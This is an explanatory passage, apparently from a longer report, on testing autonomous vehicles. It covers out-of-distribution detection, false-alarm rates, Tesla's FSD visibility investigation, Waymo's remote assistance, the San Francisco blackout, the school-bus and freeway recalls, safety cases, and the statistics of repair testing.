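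Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 6 to 24 percentage points, compared with 4 to 26 if the same totals came from 200 unrelated routes. The gain is greater when the two runs in each pair usually agree. Repeating each route three times, as Fail2Drive does, helps average out random variation, but the three runs are not independent tests. Fail2Drive's 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, or about six pairs per class, so its results for any single class are rough.

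The test scenes must also stay out of training, and whole types of scene should be new to the model. Holding back some images is not enough if they show the same streets, surfaces or props as the training images, which may have been the case with the phantom detector's test set. Fail2Drive meets this standard for now, but its scenarios are public and only its rules stop a developer from training on them. An evaluator who plans to retest a system should keep some walls, animals and road layouts private.

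None of these simulator results gives a failure rate for a car on sale. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions to simulation, but argue that robustness in CARLA is a necessary step towards robustness on real roads. That argument is reasonable for models trained in CARLA but less convincing for a production car trained on real images, which might fail in the simulator because the graphics differ from its training images, as the lane detector trained on photographs did.

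To test a production car, an evaluator can choose a few of the pairs with the largest losses in simulation and rebuild them on a track. The wall pair would be two soft panels of the same size, one plain and one printed, both of which a lidar would detect as solid. The car should approach each panel several times in random order, at the same speed and in similar light, while a recorder logs what the software detects and whether the system is still switched on.

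## Testing whether the vehicle notices that it is confused

No test list can include every future illusion, so an evaluator also has to test how the vehicle responds to things that aren't on the list. A vehicle can be safe without recognising a strange object if it detects that its information about the road is unreliable, then slows down, stops or asks a person for help. This response, called the fallback, starts only if something triggers it.

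### Four warning signs

Input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike a model's training data. Software can look for it in four ways.

The oldest method uses model uncertainty. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the software raises an alarm when even the highest one is low, or when several separately trained networks give different answers. But an unfamiliar object can still get a high probability for one label, because a network whose only labels are "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" must divide 100% among them even when the object is an elephant. Koopman warns that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases.

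Newer methods measure distance from the training data. Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, use large pretrained vision networks to turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers, z. They then train a model on ordinary street scenes to estimate how common such numbers are for each known class y, such as road or car. Adding up the classes gives

p(z) = Σ p(z | y)·P(y),

where P(y) is how often the class occurs in training. A patch with a low p(z) resembles nothing the model has learned, and gets a high anomaly score.

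The software can also look for disagreement between sensors or inconsistency over time, since a real object should grow and shift predictably as the car approaches.

The first two methods miss a convincing illusion because it closely resembles something in the training data. For example, the vehicle classifies a good photograph of a cyclist as a cyclist with high confidence and assigns it a high p(z). The other two methods are more likely to detect the illusion, as this table of expected (not measured) results shows.

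| Scene | Model uncertainty | Distance from training data | Sensor disagreement | Inconsistency over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant in the road | Sometimes | Yes | No, every sensor registers a solid object | No |
| Cyclists printed on a van | No | No | Yes, lidar measures a flat panel | Yes, they never move relative to the van |
| Mirage that looks like water | Perhaps | Not if training included wet roads | Weak at 225 m | Yes, after several seconds |
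| Car reflected in a mirror | No | No | Not if lidar registers the reflection too | Perhaps, at the mirror's edge |

Later processing can also remove a correct alarm. After scoring an image, Delić and colleagues use another model to find everything that looks like road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky, and give those areas the lowest score in the image. In their example, this removes a false alarm over a drawing on the road. But if the model labelled the picture on a painted wall as road, the wall would get the lowest score too. Evaluators should therefore test the complete system with every such step switched on.

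### False alarms at 95% detection

Researchers usually score these detectors by FPR95, the share of ordinary items that trigger false alarms when the alarm threshold is low enough for the detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar items.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame is far too high for a car that slows down at each alarm. With a camera that takes 10 frames a second, it produces 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 false alarms a second, or 360 an hour. One false alarm in ten hours of driving would require a rate of one in 360,000 frames, or about 0.0003%.

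Published results are not yet close to that, although the figures can't be compared directly because they count pixels or lidar points instead of frames. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3% on Fishyscapes Static, a standard set of street images with added objects. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 2.89% on the part of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark that contains large, conspicuous oddities. In an image of two million pixels, 2.3% is about 46,000 pixels, and the score would be the same whether they were harmless specks or one large false obstacle.

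Detecting unexpected objects is harder in lidar points. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested detectors on Spotting the Unexpected, a benchmark of real unexpected objects on roads. When set to catch 95% of the lidar points on those objects, a lidar-only detector wrongly flagged 34.85% of ordinary points. Adding information from eight cameras cut this to 10.61%, but that still meant 20.55 million false alarms in 1,960 lidar scans, or about 10,500 per scan. The scans contained only 87,499 points on unexpected objects, so the detector flagged about 247 ordinary points for every correct one.

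The 95% is also a share of points, so the missing 5% could include every point on a small, distant object. An evaluator should also ask what share of objects was found at each distance.

In the same work, the combined detector still did better than lidar alone when the researchers removed, corrupted or misaligned the camera images. Their design lets the cameras change each lidar measurement's internal description by at most 10%, which limits the damage from a bad image. This is encouraging for illusions, but the benchmark's anomalies are real objects, so a separate test is needed to see whether the design also limits the damage from a sharp but misleading image.

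### Filtering over time

The standard way to reduce false alarms is to respond only after several alarms in a row. At 10 frames per second, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce three in a row only about once every 28 hours if false alarms were independent from frame to frame. Waiting for the third frame adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 6 m.

But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever caused one false alarm will probably cause another. Suppose 1% of frames are still false alarms, but each one has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The alarms then come in bursts averaging ten frames, with a new burst about every 100 seconds. Of these bursts, 81% last at least three frames, so the filter lets through about one false alarm every two minutes.

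A longer filter removes more brief false detections but adds delay and can miss real hazards. Waiting for ten frames takes 0.9 seconds, in which a vehicle at 70 mph travels 28 m. If a detector catches a hazard in 95% of frames, and its misses are independent, it will catch the hazard in all ten frames only 60% of the time. It will catch it in at least eight of the ten 99% of the time, so requiring only eight misses far fewer hazards. No filter of this kind removes a mirage, because a mirage can stay in view for many seconds.

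An evaluator should therefore run the filtered detector on many hours of ordinary driving and count separate alarms per hour. Multiplying the per-frame rates would give a far too optimistic figure. The report should give the delay in metres next to the alarm rate, because a developer can improve either one by making the other worse.

### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Glare and fog hide the road, which a system should detect more easily than a convincing picture. The US regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, detects when its view is reduced in this way. NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002 on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six later incidents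 that may be related.

The alleged defect is that the software fails to detect when the cameras are degraded and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the software had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

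In the document closing the preliminary phase, NHTSA reported that Tesla had begun developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said publicly that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation caused by glare.

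Even if Tesla is right about the three crashes, the update probably wouldn't have helped in the other six. Photon counting could plausibly recover detail in a glaring image, but it can't recover light that dust has blocked. A failure rate can't be calculated from the nine crashes because NHTSA has not published how far the cars drove in such conditions. The true number of crashes may also be higher, since Tesla described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

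In July NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but the contents are not public. Others in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would serve well as a test plan for any manufacturer:

- How long after fog or glare comes into view does the system recognise it?
- How long after that does it alert the driver, and how long after the alert does it disengage?
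- How far away can it detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare?
- How many correct alarms, false alarms and misses did its degradation detector produce in testing, and at what threshold?

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether changes to reduce phantom braking made the system miss more real hazards, which matters because Tesla was under pressure over phantom braking at the same time.

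An engineering analysis is the last investigative step before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall (Electrek, *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, 2026). The investigation was still open on 6 August, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the radar document and false braking (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

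An evaluator can test the same thing on a closed track with low sun or artificial fog and a soft foam car in the lane. Since US highway designers allow a driver 222 m to stop from 70 mph, an alert at that speed has to come at least seven seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. The evaluator should repeat the runs in clear air to count needless alerts, because drivers soon learn to ignore a warning that is usually wrong.

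An automated driving system has no driver to warn, so it should slow down until it can stop within the distance it can still see. If glare cuts its detection range to 60 m, and it reacts in one second and brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, its highest safe speed is about 38 mph.

### Scenes the developer has not seen

To test the response to unlisted hazards more broadly, an evaluator can build scenes and keep them secret from the developer. They should include odd objects, ordinary objects in odd combinations, and illusions. Each run has one of four outcomes, as in this invented set of 200:

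| | Drives safely | Makes a dangerous mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raises an alarm in time | 25 | 18 |
| Raises no alarm, or raises it too late | 145 | 12 |

The vehicle flagged only 43 of the 200 unfamiliar scenes, but it drove safely without help in 145 of the others. The low number of flags is less worrying than the 12 mistakes the vehicle made without a timely alarm, which are 40% of all its mistakes. A detector could flag many more of the scenes that the vehicle handles safely without catching any of these mistakes.

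An alarm also has to lead to a sensible action. The models in Fail2Drive, for example, had never learned to wait at a blocked road. An evaluator can test the fallback separately by injecting a false "low confidence" signal at chosen places, such as on a bend, in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or outside a fire station. The vehicle should slow smoothly and avoid stopping where it would block the crossing or the fire engines. These runs don't depend on the detector, so a failure points clearly to the fallback.

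### Four conditions for remote assistance

When a robotaxi is unsure, it can contact a person in an operations centre. At Waymo, these assistants answer questions and suggest paths, but the car's software still does the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

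Koopman argues that remote assistance is essential to safety but works only if four conditions hold. The tests in this table are proposals.

| Condition | Measurable test |
|---|---|
| The car knows when to ask | In the secret scenes, count the dangerous mistakes that the car made without asking first |
| The assistant understands the situation | Replay requests in which the vital clue came earlier, such as a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, and score the answers |
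| The assistant has enough time and control | Measure the time from request to solution, including the slowest 1%, and count the problems that the assistant had no means of solving |
| Mistakes by assistants stay rare enough | Mix in requests with known answers to measure the error rate, then send wrong answers to simulated cars and count how many act on them |

The first test is the hardest to pass because of the overconfidence Koopman describes. For the third, an average response time is not enough. Waymo wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars receive an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, and resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. Koopman expects a person to need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene. Both can be true if most requests are simple, but help matters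 most with the complicated ones.

Outsiders can't check how often self-driving cars need remote help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies his staff asked refused to disclose this. The report also criticises transmission delays of up to half a second. Such delays would matter a great deal if a person were driving the car remotely, but when the person is advising a stationary car, the time they take to think matters much more.

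An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows why the fourth condition needs its own test. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

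Waymo points out in its letter that its software can reject an assistant's suggestion. This is a real safeguard when the suggestion is a path, because the car can check the path for obstacles, but it is much weaker when the assistant is supplying a fact that the car couldn't establish itself. For questions like the one about the bus, a developer could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If each were wrong 1% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 requests. However, a poor camera view could easily mislead both.

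### The San Francisco power cut

Koopman also urges companies to plan for many cars needing help at once. That happened on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

For the first few hours this worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96%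 of those stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest staff or first responders had to move it.

The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so not all of these stops were failures at dark signals. The same car could also stop several times, so the 1,593 stops involved fewer than 1,593 cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled". SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals.

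Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes Waymo as telling the regulator that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The city's records also show few such instances, but in one of them a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Other cars obstructed firefighters at two fires, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The city counted 42 incidents involving automated vehicles that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that many more went unrecorded. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

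A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose 70 assistants take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If an outage raises demand from 100 to 150 requests a minute, 7% above capacity, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an assistant. The waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which may cause more requests.

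Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early on, when its fleet was smaller. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Both changes are sensible, but they mostly address power cuts, which are now a known hazard. A flood or an earthquake could cause a similar surge of requests about other problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a hearing in March but declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

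The December outage also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes. Waymo states that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. An evaluator can test both problems together in a fleet simulation:

1. Replay the requests from 20 December with today's fleet, and again with twice as many cars.
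2. Cut the connection for some cars while they are waiting for an answer.
3. Repeat with a surge that the blackout setting doesn't cover, such as flooded streets.
4. Record the longest wait, the number of cars blocking a lane at any moment, and how long each would delay an ambulance.

San Francisco has asked regulators to require something similar, with emergency plans that companies rehearse with the city and update as their fleets grow. Those rehearsals should include the hotline, since dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response through it in June 2025.

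### Stopping or continuing

Whether stopping is the safest response for a confused car depends on where the car is. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two crashes in which the cars had stopped on freeways. Driver assistance was reportedly active in both, but that doesn't prove it caused the stops.

An evaluator can compare the options by estimating the expected harm of each. Suppose a car on a motorway detects something that is a real obstacle with probability q. In invented units, hitting it at full speed causes 1,000 units of harm. Slowing down causes 5 units because of the traffic behind, but reduces the harm of a collision to 300. Stopping in the lane avoids the obstacle but causes 50.

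| Chance that the obstacle is real | Continue | Slow down | Stop in lane | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.5 | 50 | Continue |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 50 | Slow down |
| 20% | 200 | 65 | 50 | Stop |

With these costs, slowing down is best when the probability that the obstacle is real is between about 0.7% and 15%. It also gives the car time to collect more evidence, which is especially useful with a mirage or a printed picture. On a quiet street, where stopping might have a cost of 2 and hitting the obstacle a cost of 500, stopping is better than continuing when the probability is above 0.4%.

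The harm from stopping also grows with time and with the number of cars involved. A ten-second pause at a dark signal is good driving, but a car does harm if it is still there half an hour later, blocking an ambulance. Waymo's blackout setting reduces that harm by making cars proceed with fewer checks, so it needs testing for whether cars proceed when they should wait. In simulation, an evaluator can send cars through junctions with dark signals where some cross traffic fails to stop, with the setting on and then off, and compare collisions and minutes of blocked road.

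## Deciding on release and checking repairs on the road

Tests of a vehicle and its fallback produce hundreds of results, and someone must then decide whether the software may carry passengers. Developers commonly organise that decision around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### How a safety case works

The author of a safety case starts with one broad claim, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on dry motorways in daylight", and divides it into smaller claims until test results can support each one. For the road mirage, one branch might look like this:

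- Claim: mirages do not make the vehicle brake dangerously.
- Evidence: 300 simulated combinations without a failure, plus track runs that gave the same result.
- Assumptions: the simulator draws the mirage at the right distance, and a car meets about 50 mirages per million miles.
- Trigger for reopening the claim: two hard brakings on an empty road in one hot week.

A critic can then challenge any line separately. In an April 2025 proposal for heavy trucks, the California DMV, the state agency that issues permits for automated vehicles, asked for evidence that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" and an explanation of why the evidence supports that claim. Test reports alone do not provide that explanation.

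The case also needs a limit on the remaining risk. If the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 clean runs, a car that meets 50 mirages per million miles would brake dangerously up to 0.5 times over that distance. If one in 100 of those brakings injures somebody, mirages would add at most 0.005 injury crashes per million miles, less than 1% of Waymo's current rate of 0.67.

A developer can add up such allowances for every hazard on its list, but the total leaves out hazards that nobody listed. A single limit on the total would also allow a car that is dangerous near school buses if it were safe enough at junctions to keep the total under the limit, a trade-off few people would accept. Severe hazards therefore need their own limits.

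### What the rules ask about unforeseen scenarios

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard, first published in 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. It sets out what a safety case has to address, with long lists of things engineers tend to forget, and calls for an independent assessor to check the argument. It sets no minimum mileage or acceptable crash rate. It allows release even though some unforeseen scenarios will remain, but requires the developer to watch for them. The main tool for this is the safety performance indicator, a measurement tied to one claim, with a threshold that, if crossed, would show the claim to be false. The two hard brakings in the mirage example are an indicator of this kind.

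Waymo published its safety-case approach in 2023. The company aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk" using several kinds of evidence, including predicted crash rates, staged conflicts and fleet monitoring. According to its recall filings, a Field Safety Committee can restrict driving at short notice, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. Waymo has not published the full safety case for any release, so outsiders have to judge the method largely by its results.

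The UN's vehicle-regulation forum has been writing broader rules for automated driving systems. A working party approved the drafts in January 2026 and sent them to the full forum for a vote in June. A new UN regulation takes effect about six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one could not take effect before 2027 even if the forum approves it in June. For now, the rule in force is UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping, which requires that the system not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. The drafts add a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and compulsory reporting once vehicles are on the road.

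| | Who judges the case | Limit on remaining risk | Unforeseen scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The developer and an independent assessor | The developer sets one and defends it | Indicators that reveal false claims after release |
| Waymo | Its own safety committees | No unreasonable risk, on several measures | Simulation, then fleet monitoring |
| Draft UN rules | A government authority, or the manufacturer where the law allows self-certification | At least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Audit of the manufacturer, then compulsory reporting |

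All of these approaches rely on monitoring after release to catch problems nobody foresaw. This is largely unavoidable, but it means the safety argument depends partly on how quickly and how well those problems are fixed.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm from a mistake in the safety case. California adopted new rules for staged release on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy. Light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

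By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below 60 per million miles. That limit is about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which is 3.77 per million miles. The requirement can rule out a vehicle that is clearly not ready, but evidence of safety has to come from other sources.

Developers also need to release software updates in stages. Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears once per 100,000 miles, in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If every car gets the update at once, the developer can expect 20 incidents in the first week. If only 5% of the cars get it, the expected number falls to one, with a 63% chance of seeing at least one. After three weeks, that chance rises to 95%. The trial cars must also encounter the relevant conditions, since a trial during the summer holidays would not test how they respond to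 school buses.

The developer should decide before the trial what would stop it. For minor events, this can be a set number. If a fleet normally has two unexplained hard brakings a week, six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks, so reaching six in a week is a good reason to return to the previous release. For something as serious as driving past a stopped school bus, a single event should be enough.

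### Waymo and the school buses

On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which a manufacturer reports a defect. Its cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the car move off.

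NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a driverless Waymo in Georgia drove round a bus while students were getting off. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened already. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at this task, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

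The Austin school district in Texas was less satisfied. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district that updates would solve the problem, although some of those cars may not yet have had the final version.

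The district's attempt to help train Waymo's cars, which *WIRED* reported in March 2026, did not work either. Koopman suspects end-to-end learning was to blame, but Waymo's filing suggests another reason. If a car has recognised the bus, stopped, and then decided to clear the way, more examples of school buses may not correct that decision.

The November update also could not have prevented the incident of 12 January 2026, in which a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a bus's signals. The NTSB lists another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

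On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query reviews whether a repair was adequate, and opening one is not a finding that the repair failed. Most of the school bus safety violations had happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents.

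NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix could be true even if the repair partly worked. The rollout ended only eight weeks after the first known incident. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those weeks and 15 in the next 24 school weeks. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate had halved. Halving the rate would still be a poor result for a repair meant to end the behaviour.

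Waymo's clean record since March is also hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened on 22 September. To settle the question, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars encountered each month and how many they passed.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction followed a similar course. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved how the fleet received information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

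Waymo attributed its vehicles' entries into freeway construction zones in May to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, began installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), is dated 17 June and describes the remedy as still under development.

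The problem came back in the autumn, when at least eight cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026). On 5 November, the date the DMV gave, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

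On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, which affected five metropolitan areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and its service on other streets continues (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*; Potter).

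Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes and the other manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). In the manual-control cases, cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

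Waymo issued an update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins, citing the recall notice, says three cars entered a closure a few days after the update, while the DMV dates its three-car entry to 5 November, the day before. If both accounts describe the same event on 5 November, the update came too late to prevent it, but if three cars entered a closure afterwards, the update failed within days, which looks worse for Waymo.

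California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has given no timetable. Hale (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, that Waymo's filing still contained no final fix for the closed-lane problem.

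### Foreseeable hazards, poorly tested

These hazards were all foreseeable, since learner drivers study school buses, lane closures and police hand signals. Flooding was foreseeable too. A recall in May 2026 covered cars that, on faster roads, might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The cars had detected the water, so the fault lay in how they responded.

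The tests in this table are proposals.

| Recall | The part that was easy to miss | A test that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | The car stops correctly, then changes its mind | Keep the bus stopped for up to three minutes, with the old and new software |
| Flooded roads | The car detects water but only slows down | Vary the depth and the car's speed, and require a stop when the water is too deep |
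| Freeway construction | Another hazard competes with the cones | Run each closure with and without a slow lorry in the open lane |
| Manual traffic control | The signal to stop lasts longer than the car waits | Have an officer hold traffic for several minutes, sometimes against a green light |

The school-bus test needs a simulated bus that moves like a real one. The fault depended on how the software predicted the bus's movements, so a bus that stands perfectly still with no traffic behind it might not trigger the fault. Engineers could copy the movements of real buses from the fleet's recordings.

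The freeway closures are also a reason to test the whole fleet. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. The cars run similar software and may pass the same cones within an hour of each other. An evaluator can simulate 20 cars approaching one closure and count how many enter it after the first car has reported trouble, ideally none.

Recalls are a biased sample, though. A company issues one when it can identify a recurring behaviour, so a strange one-off event is unlikely to lead to a recall even if it injures someone. The cases show that ordinary hazards still get through the process, but they aren't evidence that unforeseen ones are rare.

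A repair for one hazard can also make a car handle another hazard worse. NHTSA describes Waymo's interim remedy for flooding as tighter weather limits and updated maps. These changes should not affect driving on a dry day. If the permanent remedy makes cars stop more readily for what looks like standing water, they may stop for mirages too. Before releasing that remedy, engineers should rerun the mirage tests as well as the flood tests.

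### How many clean encounters a repair needs

Suppose engineers have changed the software and want to show, with 95% confidence, that it now fails in fewer than 1% of encounters with a stopped school bus. By the rule of three, they need about 300 encounters without a failure. The exact minimum is 299, the first whole number above ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07. If one encounter ends in a failure, they need 473 in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. The evaluator has to choose the number of encounters and allowed failures in advance, because a team that keeps adding runs until the result looks good can eventually get a favourable result by luck.

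It takes far fewer runs to show that a repair has helped at all. If the old software failed in 20% of encounters, 14 encounters without a failure are enough to show that the new rate is lower, since the old software would get through all 14 only 4.4% of the time (0.8^14). However, those 14 runs show only that the new rate is below about 19%.

The formula assumes that the encounters are independent, meaning that once the overall failure rate is known, the result of one doesn't help predict the next. Near-identical replays break this assumption. If a car stops for a yellow bus on a sunny street, it will almost certainly stop again when the bus is 10 cm further forward.

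Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replays of each scene and ρ is the correlation between their results. The table covers 299 clean runs from about 30 scenes, each replayed ten times.

| Correlation between replays | Independent runs they are worth | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
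| 0 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 157 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 54 | 5.4% |
| 1 (identical results) | 30 | 9.5% |

The correlation is hard to measure when nothing fails, so counting scenes is safest. For the bus, each new scene should have a different street and mix of traffic, and the full set should vary the type of bus, the light and the direction of approach. Encounters on real roads can also overlap, so 20 cars that pass the same cones in one evening provide much less evidence than 20 cars at different closures.

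Even 299 independent encounters may support too weak a claim. If each of 3,000 cars met one stopped school bus per school day, a 1% failure rate would mean 30 illegal passes a day, far more than the incidents that led to the recall. To show that the fleet would make fewer than one illegal pass a month, or one in 60,000 encounters, the evaluator would need about 180,000 encounters without a failure.

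The fleet would meet that many buses in three months, but children would be crossing in front of the cars while the evidence accumulated. It is better to get most of the evidence from varied simulations, check a few hundred scenes on a track, and then compare the first weeks of real encounters with the prediction.

### Regression suites

A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. The school-bus behaviour was one, because the feature that clears the way for buses had caused no such incidents before the August release. To catch regressions, developers run a full suite of scenarios on every new version. For each failure found on the road or in a search, they should add a scenario and some variations of it to the suite.

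Engineers learn something useful if a new version fails a scenario that the old one passed, but a pass is much weaker evidence because they have usually adjusted the software until it passes.

Repeatedly adjusting a system and retesting it on the same scenarios makes the scores misleading, even if nobody trains on those scenarios. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each of which would fail 2% of new scenes, and runs each on a suite of 100. Each version has a 13% chance of passing all 100 by luck. If the versions fail independently of one another, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 94%. If the team releases that version, it will still fail 2% of new scenes on the road, the same rate as the other 19.

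Training on the suite makes the problem worse because the network can learn the particular scenes. For example, it may learn to stop for the bus on Oltorf Street but not for buses in general.

An evaluator can keep the evidence useful by separating the tests:

1. Engineers may look at the development scenes as often as they like, and train on them.
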